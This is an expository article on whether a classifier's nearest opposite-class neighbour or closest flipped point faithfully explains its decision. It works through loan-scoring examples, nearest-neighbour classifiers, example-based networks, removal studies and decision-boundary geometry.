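# Does a classifier's nearest opposite-class neighbour faithfully explain its decision?

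## What is a nearest opposite-class explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A nearest opposite-class explanation explains a classifier's decision on one case by showing the most similar case that the classifier puts in a different class. For example, a bank whose software refuses a loan might show the applicant the most similar customer whom the same software approves. This is a kind of counterfactual explanation, which explains a decision by giving a similar input that would have received a different one. The method does not require access to the model's internals, and people with no technical training can compare the two cases line by line. How much one can learn about the model from the comparison depends on which case one picks and what one concludes from it.

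### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier takes the features of a case and returns a class. Most classifiers compute a numerical score and compare it with a threshold, assigning the case to one class if the score is at or above the threshold and to the other if it is below. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output changes from one class to another. With two features, each case is a point on a plane and the boundary is usually a line or a curve. The same definition applies with two hundred features, although the boundary can't be drawn.

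Suppose a model decides on loans based on income and savings, scaled so that a step of 1 counts equally in each. The model refuses an applicant at (1, 1). The lender's records contain two customers the model approves, A and B.

| Case | Income | Savings | Model's decision | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 1 | 1 | refuse | – |
| A | 1.1 | 2.9 | approve | 1.90 |
| B | 3 | 1 | approve | 2.00 |

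The distance here is the ordinary straight-line one, which for A is √(0.1² + 1.9²) = √3.62, or about 1.90. A is therefore the recorded neighbour, meaning the closest example in a given dataset that the model puts in another class. A is only slightly closer than B, and this ranking depends on the distance measure. If one adds up the absolute differences instead, A and B are equally far away, at exactly 2.0. The What-If Tool, Google's software for probing models, uses that sum by default, after dividing each numerical difference by the feature's standard deviation. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, chose the sum because non-experts find it more intuitive than straight-line distance.

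The choice of distance measure can completely change an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for the smallest change that would give a student exactly the average prediction. One student, whom the network placed slightly above average, had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0. With plain squared differences, the closest answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When the researchers adjusted for the different spread of the features, it was a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.0. A third measure, which adds up absolute differences and so favours changing few features, left the grade average at 3.1 and again put the exam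 score at 34.0. Someone who saw only the first answer would think the prediction depended mainly on earlier grades, while someone who saw only the last would think it depended on the exam.

### Three cases that can pass for the same explanation

People use "the nearest case of the other class" for three different things, one of which involves no model. Marchiori (2010) describes the nearest unlike neighbour as a relation that links a point to its nearest neighbour among the points with a different class label, and the label is whatever the dataset records as the truth. In a lender's files, the label might be whether the customer repaid. Suppose the files also hold a customer at (1.5, 1) who repaid in full, but whom the model would refuse. This customer is only 0.5 from the applicant and is the nearest case with a good label. It would be false to present that customer as somebody the model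 approves, and A remains the recorded neighbour.

The recorded neighbour depends on the model's own outputs. For a refused applicant X, for example, the What-If Tool finds the most similar person "who got a loan". *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package for R, states the same rule formally: return the most similar earlier observation whose predicted class differs from that of the case in question.

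The closest flipped point is the closest possible input, whether or not it is in the dataset, that the model puts in another class. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) define both this point and the recorded neighbour with one formula in their survey of explanations by example, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*. Let h(x) be the class the model gives to an input x, and d(x, x′) the distance between two inputs. Both explanations are the x′ that minimises d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x). The recorded neighbour has to come from the training data, while the closest flipped point can come from anywhere in the input space. The survey also says that the nearest unlike neighbour fits its definition of a recorded counterfactual perfectly. This holds only if "unlike" refers to the model's predictions rather than the labels, or if the two match on the cases concerned. They rarely differ when a model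 is very accurate, which may be why the literature so often overlooks the distinction.

The closest flipped point can be much nearer to the applicant than the recorded neighbour is. Suppose the loan model adds income and savings to get a score, and approves at 3 or more. The applicant scores 2, while A and B each score 4. The boundary is the line where the two features add up to 3, and its closest point to the applicant is (1.5, 1.5), about 0.71 away. No recorded case lies at that point, and the recorded neighbour is more than twice as far away. The closest flipped point can never be farther away than the recorded neighbour, because every recorded case is also a possible input.

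Finding such a point takes a search. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model's output, y′ the desired output, and λ a weight that they raise until the output is close enough to y′. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019), Yousefzadeh and O'Leary instead look for the closest point on the boundary. For a network with two outputs that sum to one, they minimise the distance with each output fixed at one half. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), they explain why they stop at the boundary. If the score changes smoothly, inputs with the other label can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so there may be no closest one. For most purposes, the gap between the boundary and these inputs is too small to matter.

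It matters what determines each example's position. The recorded neighbour is a real case, but its position depends on who is in the data. The closest flipped point depends on the model, the distance measure and whether the search succeeded, and it may describe a person who could not exist.

### From a measure of confidence to an explanation

Researchers first used the nearest unlike neighbour to design nearest-neighbour classifiers, not to explain decisions. These classifiers decide a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones. Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, borrowed the concept to build a measure of confidence. Comparing this measure with a threshold set by the user determines whether to accept the classifier's decision. He illustrated this on the Iris data, a classic set of flower measurements.

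The nearest opposite-class neighbour became part of an explanation in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves a new problem by retrieving similar problems with known solutions. According to Poché and colleagues, Doyle and his co-workers used the neighbour only to find a semi-factual to show, which is a case that differs from the one in question but gets the same outcome. Cummins and Bridge's KLEOR method showed the neighbour itself, called the "nearest miss", alongside the semi-factual. Warren, Smyth and Keane, in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, regard its use as a counterfactual explanation as fairly recent. They warn that the neighbour may lie too far from the case to explain it well, which is why many later methods edit it or build a new point from it.

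Research on case-based reasoning also distinguishes explaining how a system reached an answer (transparency) from explaining why the answer is good (justification). *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) takes this distinction from an earlier review and surveys systems in which a neural network makes the prediction and another program retrieves similar cases to explain it. A retrieved case can justify a prediction well even if the network did nothing like looking up cases. Keane and Kenny class these systems as explanation after the fact.

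Wachter and colleagues turned the computed version into a general proposal, with European data protection law in mind. In their standard example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. They argue that telling people this can help them understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before they apply again. None of these uses requires explaining the algorithm's internal logic, and they do not claim to explain it. Counterfactuals, they write, "describe a dependency on the external facts that led to that decision". They left the internal logic out deliberately, since even their small grade-predicting network had 941 weights and they doubted that anyone could convey the state of a network with millions to a layperson.

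Wachter and colleagues also noted a limit that readers easily miss. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, then under the distances they considered, the decision on that person depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it captures only some of the facts on which the decision depends. In the paper that introduced flip points, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary present them as a way to identify the influential features of an input and to explain how a trained network processes a whole dataset. These claims go well beyond the dependency that Wachter and colleagues described, and whether flip points can support them is a question about faithfulness.

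### Faithful to what?

The usual definition comes from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) puts the independence just as plainly: plausibility is the property of being convincing whether or not the interpretation is faithful. (Research on counterfactuals uses the same word for how well a point fits the real data, which is a different property.)

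Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst possible case. Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. In a second example, a program highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

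Jacovi and Goldberg also reject treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They argue that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model or task, or in a given region of inputs. This view has lasted, but researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, and it calls validating faithfulness an open problem because researchers can only use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions.

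For an explanation by example there is a further difficulty. A heat map, which marks the important parts of an input, is already a claim about the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as one. A bare pair of loan files claims nothing. It becomes true or false of the model only once a reader draws a conclusion from it, so faithfulness here has to mean the degree to which that conclusion is true of the model. From the refused applicant and customer A, a reader might draw any of four conclusions, each needing more evidence than the one before:

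1. The example gets another class. The model approves A. The literature calls this property validity, and one run of the model on A settles it.
2. The boundary lies about here. Refusals turn into approvals roughly as far from the applicant as A is. Under the made-up rule above, they do so at 0.71 and not at 1.90. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary make the general point in their study of decision boundaries: the distance to the nearest input with another label can overestimate the distance to the boundary.
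3. These features decided the case. A has almost the same income as the applicant and far more savings, so the refusal was about savings. But if the lender deletes A from its files, B becomes the recorded neighbour and the same reasoning blames income, although nothing in the model has changed.
4. The model computed it this way. It weighed savings, say, against a required minimum, or it compared the applicant with people like A.

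The last two concern the model's decision logic: which features a decision depends on, how they combine, and what internal computation combines them.

Wexler and colleagues describe a case in which the nearest opposite-class neighbour could mislead a reader. They trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and picked someone with a capital gain of $3,411 whom the network put in the lower class. The nearest person in the higher class was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had a capital gain of zero. A reader might conclude that a smaller capital gain favours the higher class. Yet when the researchers raised the person's gain to $20,000 and changed nothing else, the network's score for the higher class rose from 0.336 to 0.991. The neighbour was consistent with the pattern the network had learned but was not enough to reveal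 it, so the researchers had to plot the score over the whole range of capital gains. The network had learned to associate small gains with low income and large gains with high income, while a gain of zero, which 90% of the records show, did not count against a person in the same way.

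## When is the neighbour part of the decision itself?

The neighbour is most clearly part of the decision in a nearest-neighbour classifier. The simplest version, one-nearest-neighbour, finds the stored case closest to a new input and returns that case's label. Nothing else affects the decision, so we can state the recorded neighbour's role exactly.

Let d_refuse be the distance from an applicant to the closest stored case labelled "refuse", and d_approve the distance to the closest one labelled "approve". The classifier uses the label of the closest stored case, so it refuses an applicant exactly when d_refuse < d_approve (let ties go to approval). For a refused applicant, the recorded neighbour is the case that determines d_approve. With more than two classes, the classifier compares the distance to the nearest case of the class it chooses with the distance to the nearest case of any other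 class. The model's output for a stored case also matches that case's label, because the case is at distance zero from itself, unless an identical case has a different label.

Suppose the lender in the earlier example drops its scoring rule and decides this way. Its files hold A at (1.1, 2.9) and B at (3, 1), both labelled "approve", and a third customer, C, at (0, 1), labelled "refuse". The applicant at (1, 1) is 1.00 from C and 1.90 from A, so the classifier refuses the application. A is part of this decision, but the complete explanation is both A and C with their distances. A alone is not enough, because if C were 2.50 away, the classifier would approve the applicant even though A had not moved.

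Deleting A from the files would not change the decision either, since B would take its place at 2.00. Deleting the recorded neighbour can never flip the decision of such a classifier, because it can only increase the distance to the other class. Deleting C can flip it. Anyone who judged examples by whether removing them flips the decision would conclude that the opposite-class neighbour never matters, although its distance is one of the two that the classifier compares.

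Most nearest-neighbour classifiers find the k stored cases closest to the input, where k is greater than one, and predict the majority class among them. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) restates this rule in terms of distance. With two classes and an odd k, the classifier predicts the class whose (k + 1)/2-th closest case is nearer to the input. When k is five, it therefore compares the distance to the third-closest approval with the distance to the third-closest refusal. An applicant could be identical to the closest approved customer and still be refused, if the third-closest refusal is nearer than the third-closest approval.

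Voting also makes the difference between labels and outputs matter again. The classifier approves a customer labelled "refuse" if most of that customer's neighbours are labelled "approve". That customer can then be the recorded neighbour of a refused applicant, shown as an example of somebody the model approves, even though their label counts as a vote for refusal.

### The closest flipped point is usually not in the files

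Even for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, searching all possible inputs gives a different answer from searching the stored cases. With straight-line distance, the points equally far from A and C form a line halfway between them. Past that line, A is closer than C. The applicant's distance to the line is (d_A² − d_C²) / (2·d_AC), where d_A and d_C are the applicant's distances to A and C, and d_AC is the distance between A and C. For A, this distance is 2.62 / 4.39, or about 0.60. The same calculation for B gives 3 / 6 = 0.50, so the applicant is closer to the line for B.

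The closest flipped point is therefore (1.5, 1), halfway between C and B, where the files have no customer. The recorded neighbour is still A, who differs from the applicant mainly in savings, but the smallest change that wins approval raises income and leaves savings unchanged. So although A is part of the decision, A's differences from the applicant are a poor guide to which change would have been enough.

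Barceló and colleagues give an example from MNIST, a dataset of scanned handwritten digits, with the images reduced to black and white pixels. Their one-nearest-neighbour classifier stores images of 4s and 9s, and it correctly classifies a given image as a 4. The closest flipped point differs from this image in 13 of its 784 pixels. It is a new image, and the classifier calls it a 9 because the closest stored image is a 9. The 13 pixels mark strokes that distinguish the two digits. These strokes are hard to pick out by comparing the original image with a stored 9 written by somebody else. For this reason, Barceló and colleagues reject the common view that nearest-neighbour classifiers explain themselves. A user learns little from a list of the cases that decided the vote when each case has hundreds of features and nobody knows which of them mattered.

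Finding the recorded neighbour of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier takes one pass through the stored cases. The cost of finding the closest flipped point depends heavily on the distance measure:

- With straight-line distance, the boundary consists of flat pieces, and an algorithm can find the nearest point on each of them. For a fixed number of voters, the running time grows only as a power of the size of the data. That power rises with the number of voters, and Barceló and colleagues show that this is probably unavoidable.
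- If one adds up absolute differences, deciding whether a flipped point exists within a given distance is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. This is true even with one voter and a single stored case in each class.
- The problem is also NP-complete for yes-or-no features, with distance measured as the number of features that differ. The black-and-white digits belong here.

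Barceló and colleagues also study sufficient sets, and finding the smallest one is hard under all of these distances. These are worst-case results, but the team could compute explanations on a laptop with standard optimisation software for datasets with hundreds of features and about a thousand stored cases.

### Networks that decide by example

Distances between raw inputs become less meaningful as the number of features grows, so researchers have looked for ways to combine neural networks with decisions based on training examples. A network turns an input into a shorter list of numbers, called its representation. In an ordinary network, the final step multiplies this list by learned weights to get a score for each class. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) replaces that step with a weighted vote among all the training examples. Each example's weight is exp(−r²),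 where r is the straight-line distance between its representation and that of the new input. The probability of a class is the total weight of the examples with that label, divided by the total weight of all examples.

An example at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2 gets 0.018. The closest example from another class therefore counts against the decision more than any other single example. But the model compares the total weight of each class, so 21 examples at distance 2 outweigh one at distance 1. Card and colleagues measured how often the label of the single closest training example matched the full model's decision. The table gives this rate for six of their nine datasets, along with the accuracy of their model and of an ordinary network of the same size.

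| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, weighted averaging | Closest example matches the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (sentences from film reviews) | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.96 |
| Fashion MNIST (images of clothing) | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.95 |
| Adult Income (census records) | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.85 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.78 |
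| Covertype (land plots, seven forest types) | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.76 |

The change barely reduced accuracy except on Covertype, though it made each pass through the training data take about 50% longer. The last column matters more for explanation. For 15% of the people in the census data, the closest training example had the opposite label to the model's decision. Showing the 100 closest examples would raise agreement to 0.96 on the census data, but only to 0.83 on Covertype. One would usually need a substantial share of the training set to be certain that the remaining examples could not change the outcome. One neighbour from each class therefore approximates this model's decision, much better on some datasets than on others.

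The weights also contain information that the examples lack. In one case from Fashion MNIST, the model correctly recognised a pair of wide-legged trousers, and the closest training images looked similar. But those images had very low weights, because such trousers are rare in the data and the network had not learned to place them well. Someone who saw only the images would have trusted the decision more than the weights justified.

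In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) fine-tuned language models in the usual way, then replaced the final classifier with a simple one, such as nearest-neighbour voting, applied to the representation from the second-to-last layer. On three language models, the nearest-neighbour version changed accuracy by less than 1% in either direction, both at detecting toxic statements and at judging how two sentences relate logically. However, with one of the models, DeBERTa, the share of toxic statements caught fell significantly, by 5.6%.

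Su and colleagues use the neighbours to explain the new classifier's decision. The neighbours vote on that decision, so showing all of them explains the vote faithfully. They do not explain the original network, which can give a different answer on the same input. Showing only some of the voters is simpler but less faithful. When the closest few favour a different outcome from the full vote, Su and colleagues propose showing a selection whose majority matches the decision, which makes the vote look more consistent than it was.

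The researchers also searched for training examples whose removal would flip a decision. With nearest-neighbour voting on DeBERTa's representations, they found such a set for every test input, with a median size of 211 examples for toxic statements and about 78 for sentence pairs. They considered only examples whose label matched the prediction, which is consistent with the point above that removing opposite-class cases cannot flip a two-class vote. The network had learned its representations from all the training data, and these stayed fixed when examples were removed. Removing an example therefore cancelled its vote but not any effect it had had on the representations.

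### Neighbours of an ordinary network

Wrapper boxes fit Keane and Kenny's category of pipelines, because the case lookup makes the prediction. In the "twin systems" they survey, the network makes the prediction and the lookup only explains it. Of the 90 papers on combined systems that they read in full, 34 described true twins. A twin's explanation can only be as good as the match between the lookup's measure of similarity and what the network learned. One way to improve that match is to measure distance in the network's own representation.

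An ordinary network does not compare an input with stored cases when it classifies it, but its last step is still closely related to distance. Let h be the representation that enters this step, and let g(h) = w·h + b be the score of the chosen class minus the score of another class, where w is the difference between the two classes' weights and b is a constant. If a recorded case at distance r from h in this space receives the other class, then g is zero or negative there. Since g can change by at most ‖w‖·r between the two points, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, g(h) can be no larger than ‖w‖·r. A nearby opposite-class case therefore proves that the chosen class outscored the other by only a small margin. A distant case gives little information about the margin, because the boundary may be much closer to h than the case is.

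*Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) reports an early experiment on how often a network's prediction matches the label of the nearest training image. Yadav and Chaudhuri took 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found the training image closest to each one in the network's representation at several layers. From the first layer to the last, the share of matches rose from 0.962 to 0.998 on MNIST and from 0.328 to 0.881 on CIFAR-10.

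The rise in agreement on CIFAR-10 shows that late representations sort images by class in a way that early ones do not. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that, as agreement approaches 1, the nearest-neighbour classifier becomes a global approximation of the network. Agreement on typical test images is weak evidence for this. On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour lookup at the first layer agrees with the network 96% of the time because the digits are easy to tell apart. Two classifiers can agree on nearly all such images and still draw different boundaries in the gaps between them. In the CIFAR-10 network, the last layer produces the class scores, so neighbours there are images with similar patterns of scores. They would tend to share a predicted class however the network arrived at it.

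Yadav and Chaudhuri also tested whether the neighbours affected the prediction through training. For each of 500 test images, they removed its closest training images, retrained the network from scratch, and checked whether the prediction had flipped.

| Closest training images removed | Predictions flipped, MNIST | Predictions flipped, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% |
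| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% |

The 21% flip rate after removing one image probably reflects the retraining more than the missing image. Two networks trained on the same data can disagree on difficult inputs, and Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control in which they retrained without removing anything, or after removing random images. Removing twenty neighbours had no more effect than removing one. The loss measures how badly the network predicts the correct label. On CIFAR-10, it rose for only 30% of the test images after one neighbour was removed, and on average it fell. If the neighbour had supported the correct answer, the loss should have tended to rise.

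Yadav and Chaudhuri also removed images chosen by influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects the loss on a given test case. This flipped between 19% and 23% of the CIFAR-10 predictions, although the removed images came from a sample of only 1,000 training images. They think the small sample may explain why the two methods performed alike, but noise from retraining would also make them perform alike. The neighbours in their experiment could belong to any class, and most would have shared the predicted one, so it provides very little evidence about opposite-class neighbours.

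Later removal studies are better designed, but they mostly test which examples a prediction depends on, not whether neighbours explain it. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes a test that retrains with three random seeds after each removal and, as a baseline, removes random images of the test image's class. Both would have helped to interpret the 21%. *Datamodels* (2022) estimated how many training images must be removed before the network misclassifies a given CIFAR-10 image. For about half of the 300 test images, removing a specific set of 250 or fewer was enough. The study chose the training images to remove using a model fitted to predict the effect of changing the training set, and every other selection method it tried gave much looser estimates.

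A training example does not have to be similar to the test case to influence its prediction. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed to Flip this Prediction?* (2023), removing a single negative film review from the training set was enough to reverse a prediction, although the review resembled the test case only superficially. Conversely, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that when an image generator has a large training set, a training image that looks much like a generated one may have played no significant part in producing it.

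A neighbour in a late representation can therefore be good evidence about the network's last comparison, but not about how the network computed that representation. If the representation in the loan model that adds income and savings is just their sum, the applicant is at 2 and both A and B are at 4, so the two customers are equally close. Their position correctly shows that the applicant's total is too low. It doesn't show that this total came from income and savings in equal parts, or that one customer reached 4 through high savings and the other through high income, because the model discards that information before any distance is measured.

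## What does the nearest flipped point reveal about the decision boundary?

The closest flipped point measures the decision boundary from the position of one case. If it really is the closest, it guarantees two things.

If x* is the closest flipped point to a case x, and r is the distance between them, then every input less than r away from x gets the same class as x, because any nearer input with a different class would itself be the closest flipped point. This holds for any model and any distance measure. With straight-line distance, the region is a disc around x when there are two features and a ball when there are more. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that the radius r was a much more reliable guide to whether a network's output was correct than the softmax score, the probability-like number a network attaches to each class.

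The nearest opposite-class neighbour in a dataset sets only an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary. The classifier may well assign another class to nearer inputs that the dataset doesn't contain.

The second guarantee is that the direction from x to x* is at a right angle to the boundary, provided that distance is straight-line distance and the boundary is smooth at x*. If the line from x to x* met the boundary at a slant, one could move along the boundary towards x and reach a flipped point nearer than x*. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, state this property for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image.

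The right angle matters because of the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the score s changes as each feature increases. The gradient is also perpendicular to the boundary, since the score stays constant along it. The two directions are therefore parallel:

x* − x = t·∇s(x*), for some number t.

So the differences between the case and its closest flipped point, x*, are proportional to the model's sensitivities to the features at x*. If savings differ by twice as much as income, a small step in savings changes the score at x* twice as much as an equal step in income. This fails where the boundary has a corner, because there is no single gradient there. It can also fail when x* lies at the limit of a feature's range, such as the darkest possible pixel. The first guarantee still holds in both cases, as long as we count only permitted inputs.

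### Reading the weights off a linear score

A linear score has the form s(x) = w·x + b, and its gradient is w everywhere. The distance from x to the boundary is |s(x)| / ‖w‖, and the closest point on the boundary is x − s(x)·w / ‖w‖². With several classes, each competing class has its own flat boundary. *DeepFool* (2015) shows that the smallest change that flips the decision moves x straight onto the nearest of these boundaries.

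Suppose the lender replaces its earlier rule with one that weights income three times as heavily as savings. The score is 3·income + savings − 6, and the model approves at zero or above. The applicant at (1, 1) scores −2. The weights (3, 1) have length √10, so the applicant is 2/√10, or about 0.63, from the boundary. The closest flipped point is (1.6, 1.2), which adds 0.6 to income and 0.2 to savings, the same 3-to-1 ratio as the weights.

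Customer A at (1.1, 2.9) scores 0.2, so the model still approves A, who remains the recorded neighbour. But A differs from the applicant by 0.1 in income and 1.9 in savings, so comparing them highlights savings, the feature with the smaller weight. A is also a poor guide to where the boundary is. The line from the applicant to A crosses the boundary at a distance of 1.73 from the applicant, which is 2.7 times the distance to the closest flipped point, and A itself is three times as far away as that point.

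We can improve on the neighbour with little computation by repeatedly halving the line to A, each time keeping the half whose ends get different classes, until we locate the crossing as precisely as we need. This removes the gap between A and the boundary but not the error in direction. The crossing is at about (1.09, 2.73), which still suggests that the refusal was about savings.

### What the distance measure contributes

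The 3-to-1 ratio appears only because the distance is straight-line and a step of 1 counts the same in both features. The table shows the closest flipped point for the same applicant and model under four distance measures, all in the original units.

| Distance measure | Closest flipped point | Change in income | Change in savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sum of absolute differences | (1.667, 1) | 0.667 | 0 |
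| Largest single difference | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight-line, income in units a tenth the size | (1.055, 2.835) | 0.055 | 1.835 |

In the last row, the lender measures income in units one-tenth the size, so an income of 1 becomes 10 and its weight falls from 3 to 0.3. Every applicant keeps the same score and decision. But the same change in income now covers ten times the distance, so the smallest change that leads to approval is almost entirely in savings.

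*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives the general rule for the distances in the second and third rows. The score is still divided by the size of the gradient, but how that size is measured depends on the distance. When the distance is the sum of absolute differences, the gradient's size is its largest entry, which gives 2/3 here. When the distance is the largest single difference, the gradient's size is the sum of its entries, ignoring their signs, which gives 2/4.

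Someone who knows the scaling can undo its effect in the last row. In the new units, the changes are 0.55 and 1.83, a ratio of 0.3 to 1, which matches the ratio of the model's weights in those units. The example is still true of the model, but it would be a mistake to conclude that savings matter more. The second row shows that income has the larger weight, but nobody can recover the savings weight from it. The point would be the same if that weight were 2.9 or zero, provided the applicant's score stayed at −2.

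Real lenders face the same choice whenever they compare unlike features. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) observes that methods usually base this choice on the spread of the training data. One lender's data might make $5,000 of annual income equivalent to a year in the job, while a competitor's might make it $10,000. Suppose both lenders use the same linear score and measure distance by adding up absolute differences. An applicant could qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job, so either explanation would be correct about the model. For the first lender, the income change has a size of 1.6 and the extra year a size of 1, so the lender would recommend waiting. For the second, the income change has a size of only 0.8, so the lender would recommend earning more.

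Barocas and colleagues also point out that people cannot always change one feature at a time. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets the length of employment, so an applicant who reaches the recommended income that way may still be refused. They think the most sensible scale would reflect how much money, effort or time a change takes, although this varies from person to person. Such a scale leads to better advice but can make the explanation less informative about the model. An example chosen because its changes are easy might hide that the decision depended largely on something the applicant can't change, such as race.

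### Why searches lose the guarantee

Deep networks have no formula for the closest flipped point. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) calls the exact distance intractable and uses a first-order estimate, |s(x)| / ‖∇s(x)‖. The estimate treats the score as linear, with the same slope everywhere as at the case x. It is exact for the loan model but can be badly wrong for other models.

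Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared this estimate with flip points they had computed for a 12-layer network that distinguishes ships from planes. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the estimate was about half the true distance. For images farther away, it could be too short by a factor of 20 or more. The direction of the gradient was more useful than the estimated length. When they followed it until the class changed, the distance they covered was on average 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. For 7% of images, however, this line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary.

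A flipped point slightly farther away than the closest one can give a different explanation. In the loan model, raising income alone reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.667, 5% farther than the closest flipped point, but the resulting explanation leaves out savings. The directions to these two points differ by about 18 degrees. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that the angle between the gradient at an image and the direction to its closest flip point tended to grow with the image's distance from the boundary.

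Better searches take many steps. DeepFool treats the network as linear at the current point, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the class changes. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, tested whether the resulting changes were the smallest possible. The smallest change should meet the boundary at 90 degrees, and any shortened version of it should leave the class as it was. On CIFAR-10 images, many of DeepFool's changes still flipped the decision after being shortened by several per cent. DeepFool's changes also often met the boundary at an angle well away from 90 degrees. Adding a step that turns the change towards the gradient reduced the median length from 0.15 to 0.10, but required about twice as many gradient computations.

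A point can pass the right-angle check without being the closest. Suppose the lender also approves anyone with savings of 1.7 or more. The boundary now has a second stretch, whose nearest point to the applicant is (1, 1.7), at a distance of 0.70. The line to this point meets the boundary at a right angle, and no other flipped point nearby is closer to the applicant. A search that stopped there would report that only savings need to change, although (1.6, 1.2) is closer.

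Yousefzadeh and O'Leary therefore ran several optimisation algorithms on each image. The algorithms almost always arrived at the same point, but for fewer than 5% of images one type of algorithm found a closer one. They probably found the closest point for most images, though this doesn't prove it for any particular image. Their network used only 200 numbers per image, which makes the search easier than it would be on full images.

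Other search methods can return a point much farther away than the nearest flipped point. For one image of a ship, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared their flip point with the result of a common method that makes the wrong label as likely as possible within a distance of 0.5. That method returned an image at a distance of 0.494, while the flip point was at 0.178. Treating the farther image as the nearest flipped point would make the radius within which the decision stays the same seem nearly three times as large as it is.

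Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, start from recorded cases instead. They draw lines between many pairs of cases from opposite classes, use repeated halving to find where each line crosses the boundary, and return the crossing closest to the case in question. They compared this with Alibi, a software package that minimises Wachter and colleagues' formula. With two features and a small neural network, the average distances were almost the same, at 1.53 and 1.51. With 20 features, their method averaged 2.20 and Alibi 0.89. They attribute the gap to the sparseness of the sampled crossings, which gets worse as the number of features grows. Alibi's 0.89 is not necessarily the minimum distance either.

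A flipped point from an imperfect search therefore gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, as the recorded neighbour does. A guaranteed lower limit has to come from the model's internals. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) derives one from the largest size the gradient can reach near the case. If that size is never more than L, the boundary, where the score is zero, is at least |s(x)| / L away. For the loan model, L is √10 and the limit is exact. For a deep network, multiplying bounds for the separate layers gives a value for L, but it may be much larger than any gradient that actually occurs, which makes the guaranteed distance very short. A known limit on the slope also affects how much a flipped point reveals about the model as a whole. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that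 counterfactuals are informative when such a limit holds but not for differentiable functions in general.

### How far the boundary keeps its direction

Even an exact closest flipped point shows the boundary at only one location. The line from the input to that point meets the boundary at a right angle, which determines the boundary's tilt there but not how far the boundary stays flat. Curvature measures how quickly the boundary bends away from that tilt. Along a given direction, curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary at that point. A flat boundary has zero curvature. Fawzi and colleagues compute curvature along a direction v as vᵀHv / (‖v‖²‖∇s‖), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of s, which describes how the gradient changes.

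If the boundary curves around the case, its radius of curvature R can't be smaller than the distance from the case to the boundary, or the boundary would cut into the ball around the case. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) notes this condition. R has no such limit when the boundary bulges towards the case and bends away on either side, so a closest flipped point can sit on a sharp bulge whose tilt is unlike that of the boundary around it.

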